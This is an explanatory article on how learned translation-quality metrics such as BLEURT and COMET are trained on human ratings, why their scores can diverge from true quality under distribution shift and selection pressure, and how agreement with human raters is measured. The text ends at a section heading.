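# Do learned evaluation metrics measure quality on the texts they are used for?

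## Learned metrics and the human ratings behind them

A learned metric is a model that scores generated text and has been trained on data, usually human ratings of earlier texts. Most learned metrics come from machine translation, where they give a candidate translation of a sentence or passage (the source) a single number meant to represent the translation's quality. Researchers use these scores to compare systems in papers, companies use them to choose which version of a system to release, and some developers train new systems to raise them. Among the best known are BLEURT, from Google Research, and COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, which both date from 2020.

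A sentence has many good translations, so nobody can list them all, and human judgement remains the standard. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call human evaluation the gold standard for almost every text-generation task, but also expensive and slow. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, timed professional translators rating translations from English into Japanese. They averaged 78 seconds per translated passage with one translation on the screen and 54 seconds with three. At the faster pace, rating a thousand passages from each of twelve systems once takes about 180 hours. A team that changes its model every day cannot wait that long, so it uses a computed score instead.

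### From shared words to predicted ratings

For most of the 2000s and 2010s the usual stand-in was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002. BLEU is a surface metric, a fixed formula that counts the words a candidate translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "The patient should take the tablets with food", the candidate "The patient should take the tablets without food" scores about 0.71 out of 1. "Patients are to have a meal when they take these pills" scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. In practice BLEU pools its counts over a whole test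 set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but it still counts only exact word matches. A related formula, chrF, counts sequences of characters, which helps with word endings but not with synonyms.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, replaced the counting with a prediction. BLEURT takes the reference and the candidate together and passes them through BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained to fill in blanked-out words. BERT turns the pair into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word and one for a marker at the start. That opening vector, v, serves as a summary of the pair, and a linear layer converts it into a predicted rating:

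ŷ = Wv + b

Each training example consists of a reference, a candidate and a human rating y. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's parameters to minimize the average of (y − ŷ)² over the examples. The loss has no term for meaning or grammar, so the model learns about them in training only because this helps it predict the human ratings.

Those ratings were scarce. Most of the ratings used to train and test translation metrics come from the shared tasks of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, and the training set for the 2017 test held only 5,360 rated sentences. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a stage between BERT's original training and fine-tuning on the WMT ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions, either by blanking out words and letting BERT fill the gaps or by translating the passages into another language and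 back. They also deleted words at random from some of the results. No person had rated these pairs of original and altered text, so the model learned to predict nine automatic signals instead. These included BLEU, a classifier's prediction of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other, and several estimates of how probable one sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other. The extra stage was meant to help the metric cope with texts unlike the rated ones, which Sellam and colleagues tested by training on low-rated translations and scoring high-rated ones.

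BLEURT's main result is now dated, but it explains why the field moved to learned metrics. On the WMT17 data, which consists of news translated into English from seven languages, BLEURT had an average Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.625, compared with 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. A Kendall correlation of 1 means that the metric puts every pair of translations in the same order as the raters do, and 0 means that it matches their order as often as it reverses it. Ignoring ties, BLEURT's correlation corresponds to matching the human order on about 81% of pairs, and BLEU's to about 66%.

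BERTScore achieved roughly two thirds of the gain from BLEU to BLEURT without being fitted to human ratings. It matches the words of candidate and reference by the similarity of their BERT vectors, and it reached 0.533 with the same size of BERT. Fitting BERT to the ratings brought 0.598, and the Wikipedia stage added the rest.

COMET adds the source text. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder with training in many languages, and passed three texts through it separately: the source, the candidate (the "hypothesis") and the reference. For each text the model blends the vectors from the encoder's layers, using learned weights, and averages over the words. That leaves one vector per text: s, h and r. It then compares them element by element, by multiplication and by absolute difference, and joins the results into one long vector:

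[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

A small feed-forward network, the regressor, turns this vector into the predicted rating. The loss is again the squared error. The vector does not include the source vector s itself, because adding it hardly changed the correlations in early trials, but the comparisons with the source do help. Rei and colleagues trained a ranking variant of COMET with and without the source, using only translations out of English. With the source, Kendall correlations were 0.024 to 0.051 higher for translation out of English and 0.107 to 0.155 higher for translation into English, which the training data did not contain.

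COMET is a framework whose models predict different things. One of the original three predicts how much editing a translation needs before a translator would accept it. Another predicts error-based scores from Unbabel's own customer-support chats, and the third, a ranking model, learns only which of two translations raters preferred. A little later, *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version trained directly on WMT's 0-to-100 ratings and compared it with other COMET models on 2019 data. For translation into English, its average Kendall correlation was 0.340, compared with 0.314 for the model trained on error scores and 0.312 for the one trained on editing effort. The test also used 0-to-100 ratings, which favours the model trained on such ratings, and the training sets differed in size and subject, so the result doesn't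 show that 0-to-100 ratings make the best training data.

The same paper describes a reference-free version. The team removed the reference from the input and made the regressor smaller to match, so the model compares only the source and the candidate. Scoring a translation without a reference is also called quality estimation, and it lets a company score any text as soon as its system has translated it, without needing a human translation. However, the model can no longer compare two texts in the same language. It now depends on how well the encoder places a sentence and its translation near each other, and Rei and colleagues had themselves noted that encoders of this type align different languages poorly.

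Later metrics differ in what they predict and how they are trained. xCOMET also predicts where the errors are in a translation, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it as a baseline for locating them. Google's MetricX, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), is still a regression model. Its developers fit it first to 0-to-100 ratings and then to a mixture of those and error-based scores, adding some artificial bad translations of kinds that are too rare in the WMT data. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted for a rating or a comparison, so it needs no such fitting. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, in *CompactQE*, prompt open models of under 30 billion parameters to return a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. None of these families has replaced the others. For its 2026 evaluation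 task, WMT (2026) planned to run BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and a 2022 version of COMET as baselines alongside four general language models.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford, is a benchmark suite, not a learned metric. It runs language models through many tasks and applies many metrics to their answers, some of them learned.

### What the raters do

The target scores (y) in the training data come from human raters, and WMT's organisers have changed what they ask raters to do several times.

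Under direct assessment, WMT's official method from 2017, the rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. In 2020, for translations out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source. For translations into English, crowd workers compared it with a reference, so they didn't need to know the source language. Some raters are harsher than others, so WMT also publishes standardised scores, which express each rating relative to that rater's own average and spread. The method is quick, but it doesn't record the rater's reasons. If a clumsy but accurate sentence and a fluent sentence with the wrong date both get 60, the scores don't show how their faults differ.

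Despite its name, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is a framework for human raters, and its scores are based on the errors they mark. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which professional translators read each passage in its document and mark every error, up to five per passage. They give each error a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 25. For example, a passage with one mistranslated verb (major) and two awkward phrases (minor) scores 7. Other users of the framework calculate scores differently. Unbabel's MQM scores for COMET have 100 as the best value, scale the penalty by sentence length, and include a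 "critical" severity with a penalty of 10.

MQM needs trained specialists, who are scarce for some languages. Error span annotation is a compromise between MQM and a single overall score. The rater marks each faulty span as a major or minor error, without categorising it, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) tested the method on English-to-German output from twelve systems and one human translator. The typical rater needed 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM. Scores computed from the marks alone ranked the systems less accurately than the raters' overall scores did, so the overall scores seem to reflect something that the error count misses.

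The 2026 form of the method puts several translations of the same document side by side and describes what scores on the scale mean. In the scheme of Zouhar and colleagues, 65 to 80 means that a translation needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 that it is usable only after substantial revision. WMT adopted this version for 2026, with three translations on the screen. The archive that WMT offers to developers contains relative rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2024, MQM from 2020 to 2024, and error span annotation for 2025, so two metrics that both "predict human ratings" may be predicting different quantities.

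### Reliability, validity and the target distribution

Ratings are reliable if collecting them again gives much the same scores, and valid if the scores reflect the quality they were meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too high.

Ratings of single passages are unreliable. In the Japanese experiment, two professionals scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, about the width of one of the described bands, so one may place a translation under "light proofreading" and the other under "substantial revision". Kocmi and colleagues repeated WMT's MQM exercise on the same German passages with different professionals, who marked 0.53 errors per passage where WMT's raters had marked 3.37. They attributed most of the difference to the change of raters. They also planted passages in which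 random words replaced part of the translation. MQM raters scored the intact version higher in 78% of cases and error span raters in 86%, so the damaged version scored as well or better in the other 22% and 14%.

Averaging across passages corrects much of this. Thirteen sets of translations form 78 pairs, and both error span annotation and the repeated MQM exercise ordered 74 of them as WMT's original MQM ratings had, although the correlations on individual passages were only about 0.2. Collecting more ratings per passage also helps. WMT17 collected fifteen scores for each translation, and Sellam and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as almost perfectly repeatable. They reported noisier ratings for the next two years' tests, where BLEURT's average Kendall correlation fell from 0.625 to 0.356 and then 0.338. The systems and some of the languages had also changed, so noise may not explain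 the whole drop, but a low correlation can reflect the raters as much as the metric.

Validity is harder to improve by collecting more data. Freitag and colleagues collected new ratings for ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2020, two of them by human translators. WMT's crowd workers had rated nine of the ten and ranked a human translation last. Professional translators using MQM ranked it second, behind only the other human translation. The protocol does not seem to be the main reason for the difference, because professionals using a simple scale from 0 to 6 also ranked both human translations highest, while crowd workers using the same scale ranked them second and seventh. Some of the crowd's ranking may be noise, since its average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11. But Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd workers were more forgiving of subtle errors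 than professionals. If that happened here, a larger crowd would only have made the wrong ranking more consistent, and a metric fitted to its scores would have learned the same leniency.

On this evidence, MQM is the better measure, but its weights were chosen for reliability. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with a clear separation of the systems. Nobody had measured whether a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one, and the answer surely depends on the reader. Freitag and colleagues allow for this by treating the marked errors as raw material from which different users can derive different scores.

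Whether a metric is valid depends on what it is used for. The target distribution is the set of texts, systems, languages and raters for which someone will use the metric's scores. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two systems for translating discharge instructions from English into Vietnamese. The texts are dosage schedules, wound-care steps and lists of warning signs, and the systems are the two on offer this year, both probably fluent. The relevant raters are bilingual nurses and doctors, who would judge whether a patient could follow the instructions at home without coming to harm. They would consider a doubled dose in an otherwise elegant translation worse than any number of stiff phrases.

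A hospital translating instructions into Vietnamese could not use the 2020 version of BLEURT, which learned from ratings of news translated into English and cannot score Vietnamese. COMET can, but the ratings behind its first error-based model came from customer-support chats in twelve language pairs, none involving Vietnamese. The standard MQM rating scheme also has no "critical" grade, which Freitag and colleagues left out because what counts as critical depends on context. That is sensible for news, but in the hospital's instructions, a dose mistranslated as ten times too high and a badly garbled greeting could each be penalized 5 points. COMET would still score every page, but the hospital could not tell from the scores alone whether they tracked what its nurses care about.

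## Why a metric can part from the quality it stands for

A metric trained by squared error estimates an average. If three raters give one translation 60, 70 and 95, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 75. The same holds for any spread of ratings, because the expected squared error of a prediction c splits into two parts:

E[(y − c)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − c)²

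Here x stands for everything the model reads and y for the rating. The prediction has no influence on the first part, which is the raters' disagreement. The second part is zero when c equals the average rating. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would therefore arrive at

m(x) = E_train[y | x]

A learned metric is trained to predict the average rating that people like its training raters would give a text. Averaging cancels out random disagreement among the raters, but not any leniency they share.

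Real training sets are small and rarely contain the same text twice, so the network has to generalise from texts that look similar. Training minimises the average loss over all the training texts, so a large error on a rare kind of text adds little to the loss.

### Changed texts, changed ratings and learned shortcuts

Sometimes the texts change but raters would still give any particular text the same rating, which statisticians call covariate shift. The ideal m(x) would be unaffected, because it is right for every text, but a fitted model is reliable only near its training data. Sellam and colleagues distinguish drift in subject matter from drift in quality, and warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. One possible reason is the squared-error loss. A model that predicts 45 for two passages rated 30 and 60 has a squared error of 225 on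 each, but if it predicts 90 for two passages rated 88 and 92, the squared error is only 4 on each. When trained on output of mixed quality, a model therefore reduces its loss far more by learning coarse distinctions than by learning the fine ones needed to compare two good systems.

The ratings can also change while the texts stay the same, which is known as concept shift. The hospital's nurses might give 10 to a fluent sentence with a doubled dose, where raters of news would have given 75. Mixing raters creates a similar problem. Suppose crowd workers supply four fifths of the ratings for one kind of flawed passage and give it 80 on average, while professionals supply the rest and give it 50. Unless the input indicates who did the rating, the best prediction is 74, which matches neither group's average. This matters in practice because, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar,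 Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out, direct assessment remains the most abundant source of training data for learned metrics, even though WMT has moved to other protocols.

The third problem is that the best prediction of a rating uses every cue that went with high ratings in training, even if it has nothing to do with the translation being scored. One such cue is the language pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human scores in the WMT data range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, partly because systems of different strength entered for different pairs. To test whether COMET learns this cue, Zouhar and colleagues retrained it on altered data. With all the data, COMET gave a fixed set of English-to-Chinese translations an average score of 0.770. The average rose to 0.789 when they removed the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese training examples, and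 fell to 0.751 when they removed the best-rated quarter instead.

They then put the year of the WMT campaign in front of each translation as an artificial cue. In the training data, the average score was 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. At test time, the same translations averaged 0.737 with a 2019 tag and 0.749 with a 2021 tag. The experiment shows that the model will use an irrelevant cue if the cue predicts ratings. It doesn't measure a bias in COMET as people use it, because real translations carry no such tag.

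Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can achieve some correlation with human ratings from the source sentence alone, presumably because some sentences are harder to translate than others. That part of the correlation doesn't help anyone choose between two translations of the same sentence. A metric could also learn to rely on fluency if weak systems in its training data made grammatical mistakes and mistakes of meaning together, because grammar would then predict ratings well. Once every system writes fluently, grammar no longer separates good translations from bad ones. A mistranslated instruction such as "The patient should take the tablets without food" reads as smoothly as the correct one.

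### Wrong order and wrong scale

These problems can make a metric put outputs in the wrong order, or keep the order and shift the scores. Take three systems and two imaginary metrics:

| System | Human rating | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 71 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 73 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Metric 1 is off by 15 points on average but ranks the systems correctly. Metric 2 is off by only 4 points, but anyone who uses it to choose a system will wrongly pick B over A. Ranking errors like this affect every choice among alternatives, such as which system to buy, which of several candidate translations to keep, or which model leads a ranking. When a decision depends on the score itself, an error in scale matters too. If the hospital published any translation scoring 80 or more without a nurse's check, all three systems would pass on their average scores from metric 1. Metric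 1 also halves the apparent gap between A and C.

COMET can make an almost pure scale error, in which its scores shift but its ranking of systems barely changes. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the official English-to-German references with heavily paraphrased ones, scores fell sharply. The new ranking still had a Kendall correlation of about 0.98 with the old one, and COMET still agreed with human raters on 92.4% of system pairs.

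A shift in scale is harmless to a ranking only if it affects everything in the ranking equally. The typical score of a language pair cancels out when two systems translate the same English sentences into Vietnamese, but not when the hospital compares its Vietnamese and Spanish translations to see which need more work. Zouhar and colleagues object to averaging COMET scores over many language pairs for a similar reason, and suggest also counting the pairs on which one system beats the other. A shift that depends on writing style is harder to avoid, since two systems can differ in style on the same sentences.

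### What selection does to the score

Even a metric that is right on average will usually overrate the output it ranks first. Let the metric's score be M = Q + E, where Q is true quality and E is an error independent of quality. Both have a mean of 0. Quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, so M has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between metric and quality is

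Cov(M, Q) / (SD(M) × SD(Q)) = 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.5

Now suppose a system produces 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If Q and E are normally distributed, M is too, and the largest of 100 independent draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 2.5 × 2 = 5.0. The expected quality of a candidate with score m is

E[Q | M = m] = Cov(Q, M) / Var(M) × m = m/4

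The winner's expected quality is about 1.25, so the score overstates the gain fourfold. The other 3.75 points of its score are error, because a candidate that the metric overrates is more likely to win. Selection still helps, since a random pick would have an expected quality of 0, but selecting with a perfect metric would have yielded a candidate with a quality of 2.5.

| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain with a perfect metric |
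|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

In this model, a metric with correlation ρ gives a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect metric would give, and its score overstates the actual gain by a factor of 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.9, the overstatement is only about 23%.

The overstatement depends on the error being independent of quality, because such error makes the scores vary more than quality does. The ideal m(x) is already an average, so among texts from the training distribution, those that score 75 have an average rating of 75. In the example, a metric with this property and the same correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its highest-scoring candidate out of 100 would have a score of 1.25 and a quality of 1.25, which is the same gain in quality as before, without the exaggerated score. A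 metric's scores can stop matching average ratings in this way when it has fitted the noise in its training ratings, or when the texts or raters have changed.

A metric's error can also be correlated with quality, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected quality of high-scoring items is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. They state this for quality that varies more than the error, but with normal variables the ratio is the ordinary regression slope and holds in either case. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, the ratio is the 1/4 above. If the metric tends to overrate worse translations, c is negative. At c = −0.5 the ratio drops to 1/6, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected quality of about 0.72 instead of 1.25.

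The normal distribution matters because it makes extreme errors very rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, most errors are moderate but a few are enormous, so an enormous error becomes the most likely explanation for a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of items above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the independent error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

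They also simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. The error had half the standard deviation of quality, which implies a correlation of about 0.89 between score and quality. With normal error, the quality of the chosen candidate rose steadily with the number of candidates. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed error, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. COMET's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its errors are limited, but a few bad translations with near-perfect scores could have much the same effect.

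El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when the error is heavy-tailed, selection should keep at least roughly a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. This is about half of them at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. The limit looks too cautious for the simulation, where in most cases quality was still rising when only one candidate in dozens was kept.

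You cannot tell these situations apart from a correlation coefficient. In an abstract example from Kwa and colleagues, applied here to translations, a metric scores translations exactly right when their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, and the overall correlation is 0.52, slightly higher than in the main example. But nearly all the very high scores belong to middling translations, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 improves quality by only about a third of a standard deviation. The paper says this improvement approaches 0 as selection becomes stricter. It actually approaches 1 standard deviation, but the paper's conclusion that raising the score further eventually stops improving quality still holds.

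### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Choosing between systems raises a further problem, which medical statisticians have studied for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a quick or cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as cholesterol for heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats died of heart problems more often, and the drug reduced the irregular beats, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

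The correlation compared patients with one another, whereas the approval decision compared treatments. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that even a perfect correlation within each treatment group can point the wrong way. The same can happen with translations. Suppose a company tests an old and a new system on three passages each:

| System | Metric scores | Human ratings | Average score | Average rating |
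|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60, 70, 80 | 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 70 |
| New | 70, 80, 90 | 56, 64, 72 | 80 | 64 |

The correlation between the metric and quality is exactly 1 within each system and still 0.59 over all six passages. Yet switching to the new system raises the metric by 10 points and lowers quality by 6. The new system might write smoother prose but get more numbers wrong, so that its passages are a fifth lower in quality than the old system's passages with the same score.

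Comparing systems by their scores would be safe if a given score corresponded to the same quality whichever system produced the text. Medical statisticians call the equivalent condition for treatments the Prentice criterion. Baker and Kramer add that if the line relating the surrogate measure to the true outcome differs between treatments, one could also correct for the difference, provided earlier studies predicted the lines accurately. They say this is rarely possible because each new treatment tends to have its own line.

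Cancer trials show that the gap can be large. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Patients with no cancer left in the removed tissue had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on survival without relapse. This estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval reaching 25%. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in a different breast cancer setting, where treatment effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

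Buyse and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps, and two apply readily to translation. A treatment can affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate, as when a new system introduces errors that the metric doesn't detect. Confounding can also produce the correlation. Healthier patients do well on both measures, and easy source sentences get both high metric scores and high ratings, even if the metric can't tell different translations of the same sentence apart. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a third possibility, that the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. Similarly, a new system could raise its score by translating greetings better without improving the dosage lines. The analogy is imperfect because a metric is computed from the text whose quality is in question, while a cholesterol test doesn't detect heart attacks, so a good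 metric has a better chance of catching unexpected harm.

Validation can also go out of date. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had progressed. Similarly, a metric validated on one generation of translation systems may track quality less well on the next.

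Theory is not enough to determine how large any of these effects is for BLEURT or COMET. That depends on how the metric's errors are distributed on the texts in question, and on whether they grow as quality falls or differ between systems. Scores alone don't show this, so measuring the errors requires human ratings of the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are learned metrics used in training chatbots, and found no clear sign of heavy tails in their scores, but still thought the errors probably depended on quality.

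## How agreement with human raters is measured

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations, a process called meta-evaluation. At the segment level, they compare scores for single passages. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and compare the averages. WMT has changed its official system-level measure three times. According to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), it used Spearman's rank correlation until 2013, Pearson correlation from 2014, and pairwise accuracy from 2021. In 2024 it adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which that paper introduced. Each change addressed a known fault, but some reintroduced an older one.

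### Correlation, ties and pairwise accuracy

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For human ratings h and metric scores m it is

r = Cov(h, m) / (SD(h) × SD(m))

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The Kendall correlation uses only the order of the scores. If C pairs of translations are in the same order for the metric and the raters, D pairs are in the opposite order, and there are no ties, then

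τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the human raters rank in the same order and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is (C − D) / (C + D), which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. A metric can do well on τ and badly on Pearson's correlation, or the reverse. If its scores always rise with the human ratings but follow a steep curve, τ is 1 but Pearson's correlation is below 1.

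Ties complicate this. Take four translations of one sentence:

| Translation | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.60 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98. Five of the six pairs are in the same order on both scales. In the sixth, the raters scored translations 1 and 2 equally, while the metric scored the first 0.01 higher. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists six existing versions of Kendall's formula that treat ties differently. For these four translations, these versions give values including 0.83, 0.91 and 1.

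The way Kendall's tau treats ties can greatly change a metric's rank. In WMT's 2022 English-to-German ratings, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same passage had equal human scores, mostly because the raters had found no error in either. The 2022 version of COMET gave equal scores to 1.3% of pairs, and GPT-4, prompted as a judge, to 70%. One version of Kendall's tau, which WMT used for years, counts a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake whenever the raters preferred one translation. The GPT-4 judge ranked 15th of 18 metrics under that version and first under the version WMT used in 2022.

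Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a pair as correct if the metric and the raters put it in the same order or if both have it tied. They add a step called tie calibration to avoid penalising metrics like COMET that almost never produce an exact tie. It treats any two metric scores within a threshold ε of each other as equal, tries every gap between scores in the data as ε, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Without a threshold, the metric in the example gets five of six pairs right. If gaps of up to 0.02 count as ties, it gets all six. At 0.05 it would drop back to five, because translations 2 and 3 would count as tied.

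On the English-to-German data, the best metric reached an accuracy of 0.605. The baseline, a dummy metric that gives every translation the same score, reached 0.534 because so many of the human scores were tied.

The threshold is also chosen using the test data. For Chinese-to-English, the best threshold for BLEURT on the 2021 data did not suit the 2022 data, probably because 23% of pairs were tied in one year and 41% in the other. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that the threshold should not be chosen this way, and that WMT's procedure favours metrics with continuous scores. Deutsch and colleagues defend the practice as the fairest way to compare metrics that produce ties with metrics that don't. Even if it is, a hospital with no ratings of its own would have to guess the threshold, and would probably get a lower accuracy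 than the published one.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Averages over a whole test rarely tie exactly, but two systems can still be too close to separate. Plain pairwise accuracy treats such a pair like any other, so a metric gains or loses a full point on what is nearly a coin toss. Soft pairwise accuracy also compares how confident the raters and the metric are:

SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

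Each p comes from a permutation test. Suppose system A leads system B by two points on average. For each passage, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores. It then recalculates A's average lead over all the passages. It does this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of these shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, and a value near 1 that B is better. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't favor either system.

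| Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the raters and the metric both rank A higher, but the difference is clear in the human ratings and weak in the metric's scores, so the metric gets 0.62 instead of full credit. In the second row, the ratings and the scores rank the two systems in opposite orders, but neither clearly separates them, so the metric loses little credit.

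Soft accuracy's finer scale separates metrics better. For the 14 systems in WMT's 2022 English-to-German test, 21 metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, and five metrics shared one value. All 21 had different soft accuracies. Across six test sets, Thompson and colleagues found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics when they used soft accuracy.

In the third row of the table, the metric gets 0.56 because its scores clearly favor A, while the raters' scores don't clearly favor either system. But the raters' p-value depends on how many passages they rated and how noisy their ratings were. If A really is better, a larger set of ratings would have shown it, and the metric has lost credit for a correct result. The p-values are also limited because the shuffles reuse the passages of a single test set. As Thompson and colleagues note, they don't necessarily reflect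 how results would vary in another subject area. For example, a p-value of 0.01 on news doesn't establish that the same system is better on discharge instructions.

### The choice of systems

A metric's correlation with human ratings can vary greatly depending on which systems are compared. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined WMT's 2019 results for 22 systems that translated from English into German. YiSi-2, a reference-free metric that compares the source and the translation by their word vectors, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Two of the systems were far worse than the rest, and without them the correlation was −0.01. The high correlation therefore came from the gap between those two systems and the other 20, which YiSi-2 told apart no better than chance. Removing the same two systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81.

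Outliers can also make a metric look worse. For English-to-Russian, YiSi-2 gave one bad system a very high score, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing systems whose human score is unusually far from the median, but they warn against reporting only the correlation after removal, because overrating an awful system is a real error.

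Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive to outliers, but they still affect it. If one of 15 systems is far worse than the rest, 14 of the 105 pairs are easy. A metric that gets those right and guesses on the others will average 57%. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) includes such a system in its 2024 English-to-German ratings, with 13.5 penalty points per passage against 5.1 for the next worst. WMT flags this system for exclusion when comparing metrics.

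A narrow range of quality has the opposite effect. Take the model from the previous section, in which a metric's score is quality plus an independent error, M = Q + E. The correlation between M and Q is

ρ = SD(Q) / √(SD(Q)² + SD(E)²)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 0.75, the metric's correlation with quality is 1/1.25 = 0.80. Suppose a few years later all the systems are good, so the standard deviation of quality is only 0.25, while the metric's errors are the same size. The correlation drops to 0.25/√(0.0625 + 0.5625), or about 0.32. If quality and error are normally distributed, the share of pairs the metric puts in the right order falls from about 80% to 60%.

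The lower figure, 60%, is the relevant one for anyone choosing between two of the new systems. The drop is not evidence that the metric has deteriorated.

With only four similar systems, a Pearson correlation is mostly chance. An earlier analysis of the 2019 results found that in 7 of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below as the comparison narrowed to the best four systems, which seemed to show that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues instead calculated the correlation for each set of four consecutively ranked systems, from worst to best, and found that it varied widely with no consistent trend. For German-to-English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. To show that a metric is worse on good translations, a study has to compare the size of its errors, or at least keep the spread of quality constant.

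Organisers can also widen the range by choosing which texts people rate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for WMT's 2025 test, people rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most. That is a sensible way to use a rating budget, but agreement on these texts may be higher or lower than on a company's ordinary documents.

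### Pooling different sources

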